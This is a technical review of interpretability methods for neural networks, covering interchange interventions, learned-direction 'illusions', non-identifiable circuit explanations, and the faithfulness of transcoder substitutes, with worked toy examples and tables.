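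If a unit holds only a + b, replacing its activation on the base input (1, 2, 5) with its activation on (0, 3, 9) should leave the output at 8, because a + b is 3 for both inputs. If the unit holds a instead, the output will be 7. If it holds b + c, the output will be 13, and if it holds the total, 12.

A unit with no effect would pass this step too, so causal scrubbing also takes the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and replaces them with activations from random inputs. If the network stores a + b somewhere else, the replacement spoils the output and refutes the hypothesis. The method is weaker against hypotheses that claim too little. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation may matter leaves nothing to replace, so it passes without explaining anything.

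### Can a learned direction be an illusion?

Patching along a learned direction, like any other patch, may work through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. An input x produces three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. They call h₁ causally disconnected because it doesn't affect the output, and h₂ dormant because it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

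Here is what happens when one patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The diagonal patch works because h₁ differs by 4 between the two inputs. The patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ doesn't affect the output, but the next layer doubles the change in h₂, which raises the output by 4. The patch therefore gets its information about the input from h₁ but affects the output through h₂. Both patches have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even though only h₃ carries the signal in a normal run.

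Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, where the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find two directions for this information. One was in an MLP layer (a block of units between attention layers) that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

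The MLP layer converts 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective part of each learned direction and patched along what remained. They measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the margin between the two names. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they patched | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
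|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its effective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its effective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its power when its ineffective part was removed, as the diagonal account predicts. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its power after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation, but they object to trusting the patch alone.

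Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a genuine direction can have an ineffective part too. They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, where the effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that patching with this part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. By this test, h₃ would not count as genuine, although it is the one direction that everybody accepts.

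This calculation doesn't quite match the test, though, because it uses a vector shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line through that vector. Patching along the whole line gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. The effective part of the diagonal direction lies on the same line, so it also gives 5. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output number. Wu and colleagues are right that an ineffective part proves nothing by itself, but their example doesn't undermine the result in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs and removing the ineffective part made a large difference.

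Wu and colleagues' complaint about the size of the effect is stronger. The model gets 91.6% of the task right, but patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failed search. Their replication gave about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the measurements. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several components often contribute to the same task, and three patches that each removed half the margin would together reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that a patch can halve a tiny margin without changing any behaviour. Either way, a researcher who required a high IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction as an explanation.

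They also criticise an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could pass this test, because a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer.

The remaining disagreement is about what the diagonal direction is. Wu and colleagues show that, after a rotation, the copying network computes x − x + x. The diagonal then carries a real copy of the input, which another direction normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that in a language model the corresponding rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They find it implausible that MLP layers routinely contain such cancelling pairs, though neither group tested this directly.

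Wu and colleagues judge an algorithm by how well it lets them control the network through interventions. The diagonal direction meets that standard because it controls the copying network perfectly. But a how-actually explanation must also describe how the signal travels in ordinary runs, and perfect control doesn't establish that. Control may also fail in a new setting. Grant and colleagues extend their example of a patch that works through a normally silent unit by adding a value supplied by the context. When this value exceeds 0.75, the patch produces class C instead of the intended A, although C would naturally appear only at values of 1 or more.

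### Fitting any algorithm to any network

DAS normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, with perfect IIA, under five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why they consider it reasonable |
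|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | This holds for finite texts and digital images |
| Every layer gives different inputs different activations | It is almost certain in transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
| Some setting of each layer produces any given output | Language models seem to satisfy this in practice, although it can fail in theory |
| The network has a unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer | Modern networks are large compared with most proposed algorithms |
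| The network performs the task correctly | Researchers would seldom explain how a network does a task that it can't do |

Suppose a large network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that a certain layer holds b + c. The layer's activations are different for every input, so a sufficiently complex map can recover a, b and c from them. The map puts b + c in one coordinate and the rest of the information in the others. After b + c is swapped for a new value, the map converts the coordinates back into activations. These can be any activations that make the network output a plus the new b + c, even if no ordinary input produces them. The same method works for a + b, or for any other intermediate value. Because the map computes the intermediate value itself, the network only has to distinguish its inputs and be capable of producing every answer.

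The theorem does not apply to the two-unit layer from earlier because that layer violates the second assumption. Its activations are the same for (1, 2, 5) and (2, 1, 5), so no map can recover b + c from them.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for a three-layer network that was over 99% accurate on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the IIA of the algorithm that tests both pairs for equality dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the results of these tests are easier to find in earlier layers. With a more powerful non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The IIA of an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because even the non-linear one was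 too small to fit it.

They then tried untrained networks with random weights. On hierarchical equality, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in such a network. They also used a version of the "Mary and John" task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, yet the non-linear map reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

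They also make a high score from such a map much weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm. If a network that can't do the task reaches 100%, that score is about equally likely whether or not a network implements the algorithm. An untrained copy of the network is an easy control to run for any IIA result, and the trained network's score means little unless it is clearly higher than the untrained copy's.

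Rotations did better by this standard. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

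### Limiting the map and changing the inputs

In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They accept its conclusion in a minimal sense, in which a network implements an algorithm if a map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens on untried inputs.

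One example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child actually judges each pair and then compares the judgements, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the hypothesised algorithm applies more narrowly than the researcher thought.

Sutter and colleagues ran a comparable test on their own maps. The non-linear map did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names, but its IIA was low when the names differed from those in training. The test inputs should therefore differ from the training inputs in a respect that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as which names appear. Holding back a random tenth of the data isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on variants of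 a task, which an overfitted map should not do.

Another reply is to keep the map simple. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. If only a deep non-linear map can recover a variable, the network itself may never recover it. But some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence, and a search limited to linear maps would miss this. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained language model, and they expected the right restriction to vary between kinds of system.

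Researchers can also restrict where the map sends the activations. Sutter and colleagues' proof depends on allowing activations that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues discourage such activations by adding to DAS a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. On an artificial task, training with this penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller distances reduce the risk of using a hidden pathway but do not eliminate that risk.

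*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three ways to limit contrived maps: assigning each low-level variable to only one high-level variable, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once to expose interactions. It acknowledges that these measures "mitigate but do not eliminate" such maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes of representation leave an abstraction intact, but it takes the abstraction as given, so it doesn't help a researcher choose which of two competing algorithms to start from.

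## How many explanations pass the same tests

Sutter and colleagues' theorem depends on maps of almost unlimited complexity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) kept the maps simple and the networks tiny so that they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. They still found that nearly every network had many explanations that passed. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues borrow the term and call explanations non-identifiable when incompatible ones satisfy all the criteria in use.

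### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The main example is a network that computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output neuron.

Interpretability researchers use two strategies to explain such a network, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a part of the network that does the task, then work out what each neuron in it computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed the logic gates that each neuron could be computing. A gate qualified if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0.

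The algorithm-first strategy starts with a way to build XOR from simpler gates, then looks for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Here, a mapping from neurons to gates had to reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

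As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because in these experiments Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

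Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of circuits and the number of interpretations per circuit both decreased significantly up to four gates, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected a network that computed more gates to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare neurons for an alternative explanation. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

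They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons and an output. It has too many circuits to enumerate, so they searched only the narrow part at the end and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the wide part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. So larger networks can have the problem too, but the circuits they counted differ only in a part about as small as the XOR networks.

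The tests in these experiments were weak in two ways. First, XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interchange intervention has only 16 pairs of inputs to test, and each pair gives only a match or a mismatch. Wrong explanations can easily pass. Second, a circuit qualified if it could do the task when run alone, whether or not the intact network relies on it. The 85 circuits are therefore how-possibly explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

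### Which explanations really conflict

Two explanations may propose different algorithms, place the same algorithm in different neurons, or describe the same computation in different words. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they differ in algorithm or placement. Their detailed results for another XOR network of the same size include examples of all three kinds of difference.

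One circuit in this network uses two neurons in the first hidden layer (P and Q) and two in the second (R and S), and it has 24 interpretations. In one, P computes "not both inputs are 1" and Q computes "neither input is 1". In another, P and Q swap roles. In both, the network outputs 1 if "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the two interpretations assign the steps of the same algorithm to different neurons.

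Both readings fit because P's activation depends on how many inputs are 1. A threshold at −0.003 separates the case of two 1s from the rest, and a threshold at 0.321 separates the case of no 1s. But the readings make different predictions about copying P's activation from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0):

| What P computes | Value on (0, 0) | Value on (0, 1) | Predicted output after the swap |
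|---|---|---|---|
| "Not both" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Neither" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two readings are therefore rival explanations, and interchange interventions can distinguish between them. When Méloux and colleagues ran such interventions on the whole network, the mappings that passed included the one with "neither" in P and "not both" in Q, but not the reverse.

Two other interpretations of the circuit agree about P and Q but propose different algorithms. In one, the output is 1 whenever R is off, while in the other S must also be on. On ordinary inputs S is always on when R is off, so both algorithms give the right answers. Copying S's activation from a run on (1, 1), where S is off, into a run on (0, 1) would distinguish them, because the output should change only if the network uses S.

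For this network, 12 mappings across four algorithms passed the interchange tests. One algorithm outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and not both are. Another outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1 or neither is. These rules are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, so no experiment could distinguish them. The other two algorithms are equivalent in the same way, so the 12 mappings give only six different explanations.

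*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so a circuit always has more than one. This is not a problem if the interpretations are compatible, but two different algorithms conflict if they predict different results for some intervention. Explanations that locate an algorithm in different neurons conflict only if, according to each, its neurons alone implement the algorithm. A network may contain two working copies of an algorithm, and an explanation that mentions only one of them is then incomplete but not false.

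### Circuits that look different and do the same work

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract many and compare them. Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task, in which the model should predict D after seeing the tokens A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75. Their method goes through a model's connections and removes those that hardly affect its output.

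Most of the variation between circuits appeared even when the kind of input stayed the same. In the largest model, for example, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The circuits still looked specialised, because in every model those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models those for rare tokens were bigger.

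Makou and colleagues added the band-specific connections to the core that all five conditions shared, to test whether they helped only their own bands. Connections found only with rare tokens improved the copying of common tokens nearly as much as that of rare ones. Across the models, band-specific connections benefited other bands on average 81% to 97% as much as their own. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. In those models, swapping activations between bands gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.94, almost the same as swapping within a band.

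These negative results would mean little if the methods could not detect real specialisation, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The models had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help the models apply the other.

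The circuits from the Pythia models are therefore best understood as different partial samples of one mechanism. The core they share contains most of the attention heads that earlier research linked to copying. Some of these heads attend to the preceding token, and others use that information to find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what came next. The exact list of connections varies across frequency bands and repeated extractions, but this account still holds.

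The result would have been easy to miss under a common scoring method that keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the extraction method rejected. Scoring this way raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, making an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found that band-specific connections helped other bands. But both tasks are narrow, and all five models belong to one family. Makou and colleagues conclude that extraction is unstable and that several circuits can be adequate for one function. They do not claim to show that the models contain independent pathways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a set of different circuits that are not interchangeable.

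Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, arguing that one model can contain several distinct mechanisms for a task, all active in normal operation. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the "Mary and John" prompts, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96. Each scores the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when the model's other connections, about 96% of the total, are set to zero.

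Their own control casts doubt on whether these mechanisms are independent. When they removed only the smaller circuit, the model preferred the right name 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though 93% of the larger circuit's connections remained. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere once the smaller circuit is gone. In either case, the larger circuit's perfect score in isolation is poor evidence that it works independently in the intact model.

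### Groups of neurons and the model's confidence

In the 2026 debate about how tangled networks are, Goodfire supported its position with a demonstration on the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

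Yavuz used three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a simpler question about the intermediate fact, in this case the country. He then checked whether the model now preferred "France" to "Paris". The answer flipped in 28 of 32 cases, and doing the same with 12 random neurons never flipped it. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, he could test every subset.

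The full group was rarely necessary to flip the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Such separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the scores of the two answers. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

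Addition alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons will flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive, although subsets tended to do somewhat less than the sum of their parts. Two separate subsets that each flip the answer may therefore be parts of one sum, so they aren't evidence of two mechanisms.

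A group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying the relevant information. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons in a smaller model reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because these activations hardly vary between questions. The model's answer depends on the neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

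Yavuz studied at most 11 two-fact questions per model and intervened only at the last token of the prompt. He also looked for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons, so there may be others elsewhere in the model.

### Choosing the smallest circuit

If several explanations pass every test, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 to 1, so by Bayes' rule only the prior odds can favour one. Preferring the simplest is then reasonable if training tends to produce simple mechanisms, and is otherwise a matter of convenience.

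For circuits, "simple" usually means "small", which is still ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit. One reason is that a circuit may fail when it loses any single component but still work when it loses two together. For example, if three components write x, 5 and −5, and the output is their sum, removing any one of them changes the output, but removing both the 5 and the −5 does not. The strictest notion requires that no working circuit in the network has fewer components.

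Even that notion can leave a tie. Suppose two units each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs "yes" if they add up to more than 0. Either unit alone reproduces every answer, so there are two smallest circuits with one unit each. They are mirror images, and no preference for small circuits can choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a symmetry of this kind to show that minimality can't always single out an explanation. (Its title refers to a dead fish in which a standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions.)

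In this example, preferring smaller circuits also favours a wrong explanation. If only one unit mattered, setting that unit to 0 on an input of 1 would change the answer to "no". The answer stays "yes" because the other unit still copies the 1. The correct explanation includes both units, so it is larger than the two wrong ones.

Real searches have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why anyone should reject an entirely different candidate for having one extra node. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections in GPT-2 that gets 86.7% of the name prompts right by itself. Cutting any one of the three in the full model leaves the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduces it to about 31%. The three connections clearly affect the model's accuracy, but they can't be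 all that it uses, because the full model gets every prompt right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why many explanations fit. If the explanations are too flexible for the available evidence, it helps to restrict what counts as an explanation. If the network contains several paths that are each sufficient for the behaviour, more varied interventions are the better remedy, as in the example with two copying units.

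### Simplicity and the other explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a broader set of tie-breakers in *Evaluating Explanations*. They draw on several accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and call a property an explanatory virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. Their list includes fitting the data, making precise predictions, connecting different observations and appealing to general laws. They consider simplicity, being hard to vary and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

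Simplicity can be measured in three ways, which may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is measured by the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness by the length of its description in bits, and complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. For the divisible-by-nine task, the lookup network has a hundred hidden units and the digit-summing network only a few, so the digit-summing explanation is much more parsimonious. But a few lines of code can generate the whole lookup table, so the two explanations differ little in complexity.

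The choice of measure can affect which features researchers find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe work on sparse autoencoders that minimised description length instead of the number of active features. This avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a unique set of features. Such a criterion is useful because different researchers will arrive at the same features, but their agreement doesn't establish that the network uses them.

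An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observations according to explanation E, and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose that someone has explained an unknown network as a lookup table for the numbers from 0 to 99, and then discovers that it outputs "yes" for 117. They can rescue the explanation by adding an entry for 117, and they could have accommodated a "no" just as cheaply. A digit-summing explanation predicts the "yes" without any change. A "no" would have required an awkward exception, so this explanation is harder to vary.

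An explanation is fruitful if it accounts for observations that were not available when someone proposed it. Unlike simplicity, fruitfulness tests explanations against new evidence. It is also the most reliable of the three criteria for choosing between rivals, provided that the new observations include cases on which the rivals disagree.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly on testability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and rarely examine how circuits are related. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per gate in networks that computed several gates, so requiring one explanation to cover several behaviours might also rule out many candidates in larger models.

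Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs satisfy these virtues best. In a compact proof, researchers use their explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They could always do this by running the network on every input, but that takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation provides a shortcut, so it should lead to a short proof and a bound close to the network's real accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain informative bounds for much larger models.

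### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to serve a purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. Wu and colleagues also used this reply as part of their defence of patching along learned directions. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

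*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes the pragmatic view that no explanation of a network is correct independently of a purpose. But it holds that once researchers have fixed their questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and their measure of error, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best. It adds that people who believe in one true algorithm face the same problem in practice, because they need evidence that singles it out.

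The pragmatic reply works if the explanations agree on everything that matters for the purpose. For example, an engineer who wanted to stop GPT-2 from completing the name prompts could use either of Chen and colleagues' two large circuits, because removing either one reduces the model's performance to chance.

But the comparison with mechanics is misleading for most explanations of networks. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations agree on every possible measurement, while two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried, and differ on new ones. In the network with two copying units, for example, the explanation that only one unit matters predicts every answer correctly, but an engineer who switched off that unit to block the "yes" would find that the network still gave it.

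Researchers can't avoid the problem by testing an explanation on fewer questions, because every explanation that answered all the original questions correctly will still pass, and others may too. When the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all those that passed instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For the XOR circuit, a researcher who had tried only the circuit-first strategy would report that P computes either "neither" or "not both", and could add that swapping its activation between (0, 0) and (0, 1) would show which.

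## When an interpretable substitute computes the answer differently

Because many neurons seem to have several functions at once, researchers often train a more interpretable substitute for parts of a network and trace circuits through it. The resulting explanation can still be wrong about the network, even if it describes the substitute correctly and the substitute reproduces the network's outputs, because the network may compute those outputs through different steps.

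### From transcoders to attribution graphs

The usual substitute is a transcoder, which researchers train to predict the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input. It has a large set of features, but only a few are active on any one input:

a = φ(W_enc x + b)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the layer's input, a holds the features' activations, φ sets weak activations to 0, and ŷ is the predicted output. Training reduces both a penalty on active features and the error ‖ŷ − y‖², where y is the layer's real output. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the dominant remedy in the field is to use a substitute as a proxy for the model and interpret the substitute's features.

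Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, k, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer.

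Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this figure with the exact match researchers get when analysing a single prompt.

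To get the exact match, researchers build a local replacement model for that prompt. They copy the original network's attention patterns and rescaling factors and hold them fixed. At every layer and token, they also add an "error node", a constant equal to the real output minus the transcoder's prediction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses. If a layer outputs 5, the error node adds 1 when the transcoder predicts 4, and 45 when it predicts −40. Any transcoder would match exactly after this correction, so the match is no evidence that the substitute works like the network.

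Researchers then draw an attribution graph of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. Each edge's value is the source node's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. With attention and rescaling fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

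The graph omits some of the original model's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year, because that step happens through attention. In another example, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

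The rest of the graph directly explains the substitute. It explains the network only if the substitute is mechanistically faithful. Ameisen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this and have to check it afterwards.

### A substitute that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that even a one-layer substitute can be unfaithful. He asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. With ReLU(z) standing for max(0, z), his network is

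y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

so each output is the absolute value of one input. In training, each input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the network's own units.

Olah then repeats one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature, which adds

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

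to the output. With suitable values of λ and b, the feature is active on p and writes p. The network contains no such unit, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising p because a faithful transcoder needs three active features for p, one per non-zero input, while a memorising transcoder needs only one. Olah finds that memorisation requires both the repetition of p and the penalty, and that their product controls how much the transcoder memorises. In one of his examples, repeating p in 5% of the data was enough.

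In a simplified version, the network has three inputs that are never negative, so it just copies them. The substitute has a feature ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) for the first input, similar features for the other two, and a memorising feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) that writes to all three outputs.

| Input | Network's output | Substitute's output | Features a faithful transcoder would use | Features the substitute uses |
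|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) | 3 | 1 |

If nearly all the training data looks like the first two rows, the substitute's average error is tiny, but it can be badly wrong on other inputs.

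Olah thinks researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder redescribes the network's activations, even if awkwardly, whereas a transcoder replaces a calculation and can get the same result by a different one. This risk is limited because a transcoder must match the network after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But the example shows that the calculations can still differ within a single step.

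A memorising feature in a transcoder isn't always a mistake. Language models very likely memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should have features for those texts. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't settle whether the network has memorised anything.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the simplified network and its substitute have these Jacobians:

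| | Network: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Substitute: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network and the substitute produce exactly the same output at p, but in the network each output depends only on its own input, while in the substitute it depends on all three.

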